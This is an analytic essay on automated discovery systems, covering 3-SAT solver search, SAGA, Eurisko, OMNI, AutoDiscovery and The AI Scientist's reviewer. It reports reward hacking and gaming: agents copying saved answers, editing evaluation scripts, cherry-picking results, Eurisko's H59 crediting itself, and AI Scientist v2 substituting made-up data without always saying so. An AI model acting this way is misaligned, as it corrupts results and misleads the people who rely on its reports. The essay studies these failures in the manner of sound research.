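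By the end, the meta-agent had set the multiplier of the human-written objective to zero. This change came too late to affect the search, but it shows that the system could remove the only objective a person had written.

### Consensus against a fixed expert objective

Zhang and colleagues tuned the starting solver, but design 340, the best solver by the original consensus ranking, was still much faster. On new problems with 1,810 variables, design 340 needed a median of about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for the tuned solver. With 2,560 variables, it needed a median of 655,000, while the tuned solver had solved fewer than half the problems after 25 million steps.

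Further searches with different objectives tested whether the consensus was responsible for the earlier result. The measure of success was "reach", the largest problem size at which a solver finished more than half of 100 problems within a fixed budget. Every search began with a solver with a reach of 453.

| Objective used in the search | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
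| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Fixed expert objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Fixed share of problems solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Fixed objective written by a model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Fixed average of log results, first run | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Fixed average of log results, second run | 453 | 453 | 57 |

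The best result came from a run that used the human-written objective without revision. That run also produced the fastest solver in the study, which needed 497,000 steps at 2,560 variables. But a second run with the same settings stopped at 640 variables.

The test sizes rise in steps of about 41%, from 453 to 640, 905, 1,280, 1,810 and 2,560. The two expert runs finished four steps apart purely by chance. Full consensus finished one step ahead of the version without the meta-agent, but each was run only once, so that difference could easily be chance too.

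The same applies to comparing consensus with the expert objective. If they were equally good and no runs tied, a consensus run would land between two expert runs one time in three. The results don't show that consensus is better, worse or more reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe its ranking as stable, meaning that the order of solvers barely changes under different settings. For example, nine of the top ten solvers stay in the top ten when the meta-agent's multipliers apply. They would need many repeated runs to show that consensus makes the outcome of a search more predictable. Their original search reached 1,810, but it doesn't count as a repeat because it combined work from several separate searches.

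The bottom half of the table gives clearer evidence that a poor fixed objective can stall a search. For example, the objective based on 320 variables can't distinguish between solvers that handle that size, and the starting solver was already past that size. Zhang and colleagues chose such objectives because earlier results had exposed their flaws, so these runs show what a bad choice can do but not how often people make one. The fixed model-written objective did as well as full consensus at 56 designs.

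The research goal was to solve hard, large 3-SAT problems in general, but every experiment during the search used "planted" problems, which are built around a hidden solution. In a further test on one set of hard problems without a planted solution, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps, while the tuned original needed 71,000. On an easier set, design 340 was faster. All 42 objectives drew on the same planted experiments, so none of them could reveal this weakness and no vote could have corrected it.

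### Does revision just move the problem up a level?

A system that revises its objectives needs a criterion for judging the revisions. That criterion is itself an objective, and a search can exploit its flaws too. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that a higher-level objective "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

Some systems use a portfolio of objectives so that no single one decides everything, but the rule for combining their votes is still a criterion. It gives an objective more weight for agreeing with the others, whether or not that objective is accurate. The easiest way to write an influential objective is therefore to make a near-copy of a popular one, and each copy also adds weight to the group it joins.

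In SAGA, the highest criterion is the written goal as a model interprets it. A semi-pilot run on DNA sequences illustrates the risk of this. The aim was to design sequences that switch genes on in liver cells but not in other cells. In the second round, the planner penalized any sequence in which the share of the letters G and C differed from 45%. In the third, it ignored penalties up to 0.15, so a sequence with 55% G and C would go from a penalty of 0.10 to none without changing. The planner also began to accept weaker matches to liver-specific patterns and to ignore slight activity in other cells.

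The planner made these changes for sensible reasons, to ignore noise and focus on serious faults, and the scientist approved the new objectives. But a system that was lowering its standards to make progress could make the same edits and give the same reasons. Du and colleagues can tell the difference only because they measure every round with the same separate set of metrics, which the planner can't revise.

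The objection is weaker in one respect, because the outer loop usually has far fewer chances to exploit an error in its criterion. The antibiotic search could score up to 10,000 molecules, while an outer loop may revise its objectives only a few times. With the same kind of random noise as in the search over 2,500 probe designs, the best-scoring of 10,000 equally good options would look about 3.9 standard deviations better than it is, but the best of three only about 0.8. However, a mistake in an objective affects every candidate in the next round, and the advantage shrinks if the system tries thousands of objectives.

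Selecting on a score doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI research agent and selected versions by a numeric grade. The researchers then tested the agents for reward hacking on a different task, writing fast code for graphics chips. The original agent hacked 55% of the time, a later version 39%, and the latest version tested 32%, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't know which changes caused the improvement. The grade also didn't measure hacking, so selecting on it didn't guarantee a lower rate.

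Agents in other self-improving loops have cheated outright. In early tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found saved result files and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis problems, but 68.1% after the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools. An outer loop that received only the perfect score would mark the objective as met and move on to another one.

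Adding a checker, such as the hack detector in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, helps only up to a point, because a program could fool the checker too.

The regress ends only at something the loop can't change. Janus, for instance, calibrates its evaluators on real outcomes. In the 3-SAT study, the fixed parts were the test schedule and the code that ran it. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents more freedom in preliminary experiments, the agents drifted from the goal, edited evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results. The fixed tests prevented such edits, although they covered only planted problems.

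In biology, the fixed point for checking objectives is usually an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory therefore can't test every change to an objective. SAGA's 28 compounds and 24 nanobodies went to the laboratory after the searches had finished, so none of the results corrected the objectives used in those searches.

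## What does a system pursue when it picks its own problems?

SAGA's planner can add, drop and reweight objectives, but a person still writes the goal. Other systems go further and choose the problem too. AutoDiscovery, for example, starts with a dataset and a budget of experiments but no question to answer.

Choosing a problem needs its own criterion. An evaluator can compare two programs by running them, but a statistical test can only show whether a hypothesis holds in the data, not whether it was worth testing. Lenat (1976) observed in *AM* that, in most fields, solving a given problem is easier than proposing a new one that is both interesting and manageable.

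### Novelty, interest and surprise

Designers have mostly tried three criteria, and each can give a high score to a useless problem.

| Criterion | What scores well | When the system can compute it | A useless problem that scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A problem unlike earlier ones | Before the experiment | The same question about yet another arbitrary subgroup |
| Judged interestingness | A problem that a rule or a model rates as worthwhile | Before the experiment | An impressive question that the data can't answer |
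| Surprise | A result that contradicts expectations | After the experiment | A question whose answer looks odd because of a recording error |

Novelty alone gives little guidance because so many problems are new. In a dataset with 20 yes-or-no columns, a system can define a subgroup by choosing, for each column, to require "yes", require "no" or ignore it. That gives about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible subgroups, and a question about any of them may be new.

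Interestingness is closer than surprise to what scientists care about, but they often disagree about what is interesting. Surprise has a more exact definition, but every score requires an experiment, so a system that pursues surprise has to guess where to find it next.

### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's program AM explored mathematics using interestingness rules that Lenat wrote by hand. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and others estimated how interesting each concept was. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the best supporting reasons.

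One heuristic was to loosen any condition that almost nothing satisfied. When AM looked for pairs of equal sets, it found very few, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length as", a first step toward the idea of number. Another heuristic was to study the extreme cases of a function. Applied to the divisors of a number, this picks out numbers with as few divisors as possible, which are the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, although it could not prove anything.

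AM had no goal that determined when it should stop, and its work got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat later attributed this decline to the way AM made new concepts, which was by changing short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, small changes to useful definitions often produced other useful definitions. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the changes produced anything useful. AM's early success therefore owed a lot to Lenat's having written its concepts in Lisp.

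AM also could not write good heuristics for the new concepts it found. Its successor, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could create, test and modify them. Each heuristic had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it and monitored it closely. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to the conjecture.

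This was reward hacking, decades before language models. Worth was supposed to measure usefulness, but it depended partly on a record that the heuristics could edit. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. He eventually solved the problem with a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not change.

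A second faulty heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that Eurisko had created. By luck, the heuristic eliminated itself early on, which solved the problem.

Eurisko's best-known success was on a problem Lenat chose. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, then selected "Games" as the topic. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets and drew design rules from the results. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes. For example, one kind of damage cut a crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

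Lenat reviewed the runs after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited about 60% of the first win to himself and 40% to Eurisko. This is only his estimate, but few published accounts of automated discovery give such a figure.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

Hand-written rules cover only the kinds of interest their author thought of. *OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to choose training tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world.

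An older criterion, learning progress, favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This filters out tasks that are already easy or still impossible, but it doesn't filter out trivial variations. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three, while learning little that is new. OMNI therefore tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks it which of the others would be interesting. It then trains the agent mainly on tasks that the model picks and that also show learning progress.

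In its experiments, OMNI beat random task selection and selection by learning progress alone. But the researchers had deliberately filled the task list with repetitive variations, so these results mostly show that a model can recognize a kind of dullness people had already identified.

The original OMNI selected from a set of tasks that people had defined. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed that limit by having models write the tasks as code:

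1. A language model reads descriptions of related earlier tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one, such as crossing a gap on moving platforms.
2. A model writes a program that creates the simulated environment, the rewards and the test for success.
3. A model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task. If it succeeds, the task joins the archive as a starting point for others. If it fails, the system can try an easier version.

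Models thus choose the problem, define success and write the scoring code. The physics simulator stays fixed, so the models can't make a robot pass through a wall. But if the success test for "cross the gap" only checks the robot's height, a robot that jumps on the spot might pass, and the false success would enter the archive and influence later tasks.

The AI Scientist, a pipeline that also writes papers, similarly has a model rate its own research ideas. Any such rating depends on a model's opinion of a description, so it has the usual weaknesses of model judges. AutoDiscovery tries to avoid this by scoring a problem only after an experiment.

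### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests hypotheses on datasets in fields such as biology and economics. One agent proposes an analysis, and another writes a hypothesis that predicts the result. A third gets up to six attempts to write Python code that tests the hypothesis. Other agents interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.

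The system then measures how much the result changed the model's "belief", meaning how often the model answers "true" when asked about the hypothesis. It asks *n* times with only the hypothesis and *n* times with the experimental results added. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o with *n* = 30.

A Beta distribution turns these counts into a range of plausible values for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Beta(*a*, *b*) has the mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as *a* and *b* grow. AutoDiscovery starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally plausible. If *k*₁ answers are "true" before the evidence and *k*₂ after it, the two distributions are

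before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + (*n* − *k*₁) + (*n* − *k*₂))

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed. It is zero if the two are identical. The unit here is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the model gives ten answers each time, with two "true" answers before the evidence and ten after. The distributions are Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 3/12 = 0.25, and Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 13/22 = 0.59. If B is the beta function, which scales each distribution so that its total probability is 1, the divergence is

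ln(B(3, 9)/B(13, 9)) − 10 × (1/13 + 1/14 + … + 1/21) = 8.58 − 5.42 = 3.16 nats

Although all ten later answers were "true", the second mean is only 0.59 because the formula also counts the earlier answers. Agarwal and colleagues kept the earlier answers because the model did not combine old and new evidence well on its own. GPT-4o's initial belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After the model read 25 statements for this claim and 25 against it, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. The explicit calculation gives 0.74.

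A result counts as a surprise only if the divergence is large and the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model's judgment of whether the hypothesis is more likely true or false has changed. A few cases with ten answers each show the effect.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence in nats | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 1 |
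| 6 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1 |

With six "true" answers before the evidence and ten after, both means are above 0.5. The result strengthens an existing belief, so the reward is zero. With four before and six after, the change is much smaller, but the mean reaches 0.5 and the search gets the full reward.

In February 2026, the team replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean, because the sharp cut-off discarded useful information. The model can now choose from five answers ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or decline to comment.

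### Searching for the next surprise

AutoDiscovery has to decide which earlier result to follow up, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and hypotheses that follow from it are its children. The system gives each node *H* a score:

score(*H*) = surprises in *H*'s branch / *N*(*H*) + *C* × √(2 ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*H*))

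*N* is the number of visits to a node and its descendants. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, the second favours branches the system has rarely tried, and *C* sets the balance between them.

Suppose *C* is 1 and a parent with 13 visits has two children. One branch has produced six surprises in ten visits, and the other has produced one in two. The first scores 0.60 + 0.72 = 1.32, and the second scores 0.50 + 1.60 = 2.10. The system tries the second branch, despite its lower success rate, because two visits reveal little about it.

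A rule called progressive widening limits how many children a node can have for a given number of visits. If the node is below its limit, the model reads all the experiments between that node and the root, then writes a new hypothesis. Otherwise, the search moves down to the best-scoring child and repeats the check. After each experiment, the system updates the counts along the whole branch.

### Are the surprises interesting?

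Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. Its lead over a greedy search, which always follows the highest-scoring branch, disappeared when the team replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model.

These counts show that the search is good at surprising the model. To find out whether it also surprises people, the team compared four rewards in the same tree search. One was Bayesian surprise, and the others came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people then rated each hypothesis.

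| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence for measuring a change in belief instead of asking for an opinion. About two-thirds of AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised people, compared with about a fifth for the next best reward.

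In the other columns, people found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful under all four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. They may be right, but these results still provide no evidence that pursuing surprise leads to more worthwhile problems.

The "experts" had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, but not necessarily in the subject they were judging. They were recruited through the survey platform Prolific and typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The survey asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether its result surprised them, so the surprise ratings presumably come from comparing those beliefs with the results. People who called themselves highly familiar with a dataset and its field were surprised almost as often (0.62) as those with low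 familiarity (0.64), which is somewhat reassuring.

### Surprises that earlier results had already explained

The original AutoDiscovery doesn't account for its earlier discoveries when it measures the model's belief in a hypothesis. Suppose it finds, against the model's expectations, that larger lakes in a dataset have fewer fish species. It might then test whether smaller lakes have more. The model's initial belief about this second hypothesis would be just as wrong, so the system could earn another reward for the same finding.

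Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, address this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its initial belief. They count a result as a surprise if the experiment then changes the average belief by at least 0.3. If the first lake result raises the initial belief about small lakes from 0.2 to 0.7, and the experiment raises it to 0.8, the change is 0.1 instead of 0.6, so the result no longer counts as a surprise.

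Across five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses from 85.1 to 53.3, a net fall of 37%. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier evidence also misled the model in some cases and created new surprises.

Human experts supported the correction, though less strongly. They thought that earlier discoveries were informative about 13 of the 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of the 32 in social science.

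Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. The reward helped choose a branch, but the system then picked at random from the hypotheses the model had already written for that branch. The new search instead removes near-duplicates of earlier hypotheses, skips any hypothesis for which earlier results change the model's belief by more than 0.2, and picks the remaining one that least resembles previous work.

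With a budget of 500 hypotheses, the new search found about 41 more of the corrected surprises than the original, a gain of 31%. About half of the gain came from removing duplicates, since the new search led the original with duplicates removed by only about 21. GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs for both the filter and the final count, so the filter may partly be selecting hypotheses that suit the measure. The team has not yet tested whether people find the additional discoveries more surprising.

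The follow-up brings novelty back as a second criterion because a search guided by surprise alone kept returning to the same places. But Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that avoids familiar ground may skip hypotheses that deserve another look with stronger or conflicting evidence.

### Does the reward measure the model's ignorance?

A result can surprise a model because it is new to science or because the model lacks knowledge that specialists have had for years, and the reward is the same in both cases. A branch where the model predicts results badly will also tend to earn more rewards than one where it predicts them well. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated as likely but the data did not support.

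Agarwal and colleagues accept that the system expands the model's own knowledge, and call this a simplifying assumption. They expect the limits of models' knowledge to approach those of human knowledge quickly, especially for models that can look things up. They point to the 67% agreement with people, and suggest using the scientific literature when measuring the model's belief.

This reply is reasonable for surprises that come from ignorance, since a model that has read the relevant papers should no longer be surprised by their findings. But errors will still surprise a well-informed model, so a search for surprises will tend to collect them.

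Suppose the model considers 100 hypotheses unlikely and is right about 95 of them. If the tests detect 80% of real effects and wrongly support 5% of false hypotheses, they will support four of the five true hypotheses and about five of the 95 false ones. More than half of the surprising findings would then be false, even though the tests worked as designed. A small dataset can also fail to show a real effect and make a correct belief look wrong.

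Students at the University of Washington saw both the benefits and the problems of AutoDiscovery when they used it on materials science data. The Allen Institute for AI, which helped develop the system, describes their projects in *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026). One group found signs that routine battery health tests may speed up a battery's ageing. The evidence is only a correlation, so it would take a controlled experiment to show whether the tests cause the ageing.

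Another group gave AutoDiscovery data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. With measurements from real reactor experiments, it produced about 15 possible leads. The students blamed the simulated data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a third group got a promising lead from six million polymer simulations.

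In all these projects, people chose the dataset and then decided which surprises deserved attention. Ai2 reports that, if anything, researchers had to use more judgement when working with the system.

### Who chose the problem?

AutoDiscovery can only analyse data that already exist. Discovery programs in the 1980s had a similar limit. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, pointed out that a program proposing a laboratory procedure would have to wait for a person to carry it out. A program could experiment directly only in fields such as mathematics and games, or inside a simulator, where it could never discover anything the simulator's rules left out.

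*Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that removes much of that wait. The system connects language model agents to automated equipment that grows yeast and measures the chemicals in its cells. Software that learns logical rules from existing data guides the agents toward hypotheses that the equipment can test. In the system's experiments, the amino acid glutamate strengthened the growth-slowing effect of a compound called spermine, and a related compound partly protected yeast from formic acid.

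The agents propose the specific hypotheses, but people chose the organism, the kinds of measurement and the form a hypothesis can take. Experiments on the yeast provide an outside check on those hypotheses, but they can't show whether the interaction between glutamate and spermine was worth investigating.

The division of work can be much harder to see. Suppose a company announces that a large group of agents has searched DNA databases and found an unknown family of enzymes. Readers could not tell from the announcement alone who chose the problem.

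If someone told the agents to look for a certain kind of enzyme in a particular group of genes, a person chose the problem and the agents carried out a very large search. If the instructions were only to find something interesting in the databases, the agents chose the problem themselves. Laboratory tests couldn't show who chose it, because the enzymes would be the same either way. The original instructions could show this, along with a record of the other candidates and who picked this one.

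## Can a system judge its own finished research?

AutoDiscovery's users still decide which of its surprising findings deserve attention. An AI-scientist pipeline can automate that decision too. It comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper, then a language model reviews the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The best-known pipeline is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the original version. People gave it a small working program, such as code that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. A model proposed changes to the program, rated its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, all for less than $15. GPT-4o then reviewed the paper, and the system could use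 the review scores when it proposed further ideas.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, present a newer version that writes its own starting code:

1. A person names a subfield of machine learning. A model builds up an archive of research ideas within it, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiments. The system searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
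2. The model defines the metrics for the chosen idea.
3. The system runs experiments as a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. If the code crashes or a vision model finds fault with the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. Among the working nodes, GPT-4o picks the most promising ones to develop.
4. The search moves from a working prototype to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally to ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. A model picks the best node from each stage as the starting point for the next.
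5. A model writes the paper, including the citations and figures.
6. The Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. It follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

| Choice | Who makes it in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | A person sets the subfield, and a model picks the question |
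| Which metric defines success | A model, after it has had the idea |
| How to score each candidate | A model writes the code that measures results, and GPT-4o compares the nodes |
| Which results to accept | The Automated Reviewer gives a verdict, but people chose which papers to submit |

An AlphaEvolve user sets the metric before the search begins. Here, the model that proposed the idea also decides how to measure it, so nothing prevents it from choosing a metric that makes the idea look better than it is.

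### How accurate is the Automated Reviewer?

Yamada and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with real decisions at ICLR, a leading conference that also publishes its rejections. For a human baseline, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which about 10% of submissions went to two separate committees. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other committee agreed.

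| | Automated Reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (share of rejected papers it would accept) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| False-negative rate (share of accepted papers it would reject) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The reviewer's figures are for papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so it can't have memorized the decisions. On older papers, its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.69.

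The human committee and the Automated Reviewer have equal scores but make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. The 2024 reviewer was stricter, with a false-positive rate of 0.31 on ICLR papers from 2022.

The comparison is also inexact because the human figures come from a different set of papers, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. This particularly affects the F1 score, where the Automated Reviewer seems to beat people by 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are good, so it tends to be higher when the sample contains more good papers. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 sample, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. With the same error rates and 27%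 good papers, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would fall to about 0.51, eliminating most of its lead.

One line in the prompt can change the balance between false positives and false negatives. In a test with a single review per paper, the standard prompt gave a false-positive rate of 0.45 and a false-negative rate of 0.15. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain changed these to 0.18 and 0.41, while adding one to accept when uncertain changed them to 0.88 and 0. Yamada and colleagues kept the standard prompt because neither addition meaningfully improved the overall results. Whoever writes the prompt therefore helps decide which results the system accepts, even if a model gives every verdict.

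### What an acceptance is worth

As with AutoDiscovery's surprises, the share of accepted papers that are good depends on how many good ones the reviewer receives, as well as on its error rates:

share of accepted papers that are good = *p*(1 − FNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Here *p* is the share of all papers that deserve acceptance, FNR is the false-negative rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

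Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 papers and 5% of them, or 50, deserve acceptance. The Automated Reviewer accepts 83% of those, or about 42 papers, and 52% of the other 950, or 494 papers. Only about 8% of the papers it accepts deserve acceptance.

| Share of papers that deserve acceptance | Share among those the Automated Reviewer accepts | Share among those a human committee accepts |
|---|---|---|
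| 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 30% | 41% | 55% |
| 50% | 61% | 74% |

Human reviewers would also struggle with a flood of weak papers. If only 5% of submissions deserved acceptance, most of the papers a committee accepted would be undeserving.

The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more useful. In the example, it rejects about 464 papers, of which only eight or nine deserve acceptance. It could therefore remove almost half of the output before a person reads the rest, but it would also discard one good paper in six.

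The 5% is an assumption, and the error rates come from papers written by people. The rates may be higher for generated papers, which can combine fluent writing with false results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which fabricated papers received scores high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper changed its score even though the reported content stayed the same.

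Yamada and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer gives The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when newer models write them. Newer models probably do better research, but they also write more convincingly, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

### A blind test at a workshop

Human peer review provides an outside check. With the organizers' permission, Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 on unexpected and negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

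One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers match the average human submission. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

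People also did a lot of filtering before submission. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop and seemed feasible, whether the code ran and tested the right hypothesis, and whether the paper had broken citations or missing figures.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
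| The effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

For the pest paper, the team also found suitable real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer ideas toward fields such as agriculture and public health. Nobody edited the text or experiments of any submitted paper.

Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many others. But someone would have had to find those three among the rest. If all 136 applied ideas had received 16 attempts, and each attempt had produced a paper, there would have been 2,176 papers to choose from. A reviewer that accepts half of the weak papers could not have picked out the one that people chose.

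The Automated Reviewer's judgments of the three finalists matched people's. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard for a leading conference. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the workshop's standard. This is encouraging, but three papers are too few to show that the adjusted reviewer is reliable, and the agreement means less if the team adjusted the prompt after learning the workshop's verdicts.

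### Flaws that a finished paper can hide

The Automated Reviewer reads the paper but not the code or the experiment logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, investigated what such a reviewer could miss. They tested two pipelines, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a release that needs no starting code.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for four pitfalls, using a task they invented so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels it "accept" or "reject". One rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The pipelines had to develop a method for predicting the labels and write a paper about it.

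**Choosing easy benchmarks.** The pipelines had to pick four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard each one was. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when it saw only the datasets' names, with 18% of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share rose to 47% when it also saw the best earlier score on each dataset.

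To test whether the two pipelines trained on test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the pipeline had used the test labels. Neither pipeline did, but The AI Scientist v2 still scored above the limit in five of 20 runs, including three with a perfect 100%, because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up examples. Its papers did not always mention the replacement.

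To test whether the two pipelines would report only the more flattering metric, the researchers gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that lowered one more than the other. They found no sign that either pipeline favoured the higher score, though the order of the metrics did affect Agent Laboratory's choice. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric and used others, including some it had devised.

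The clearest failure was picking results by their test scores. A researcher should choose a method using training and validation data, then use the test data once to measure how well it works. Both pipelines gave the test scores to the model that chose which experiment to take forward.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether test scores affected which experiment a system chose. They took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. It never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less.

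The best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, as in the search over probe designs. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors on 1,000 test examples, the best will on average score about 1.7 percentage points too high. A paper that reports only the best method shows no sign of this, and running its code again gives the same inflated score.

### How much do logs and code help?

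Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for the pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting the flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
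| Picking results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The improvement in detecting training on test data is probably overstated. The pipelines rarely or never did this on their own, so the researchers created examples by editing the code and logs of existing projects. If they left the papers unchanged, a model that saw only the paper had nothing to find. But accuracy also rose by about 15 points for benchmark choice and by more than 16 for selection by test score, both of which the pipelines did on their own.

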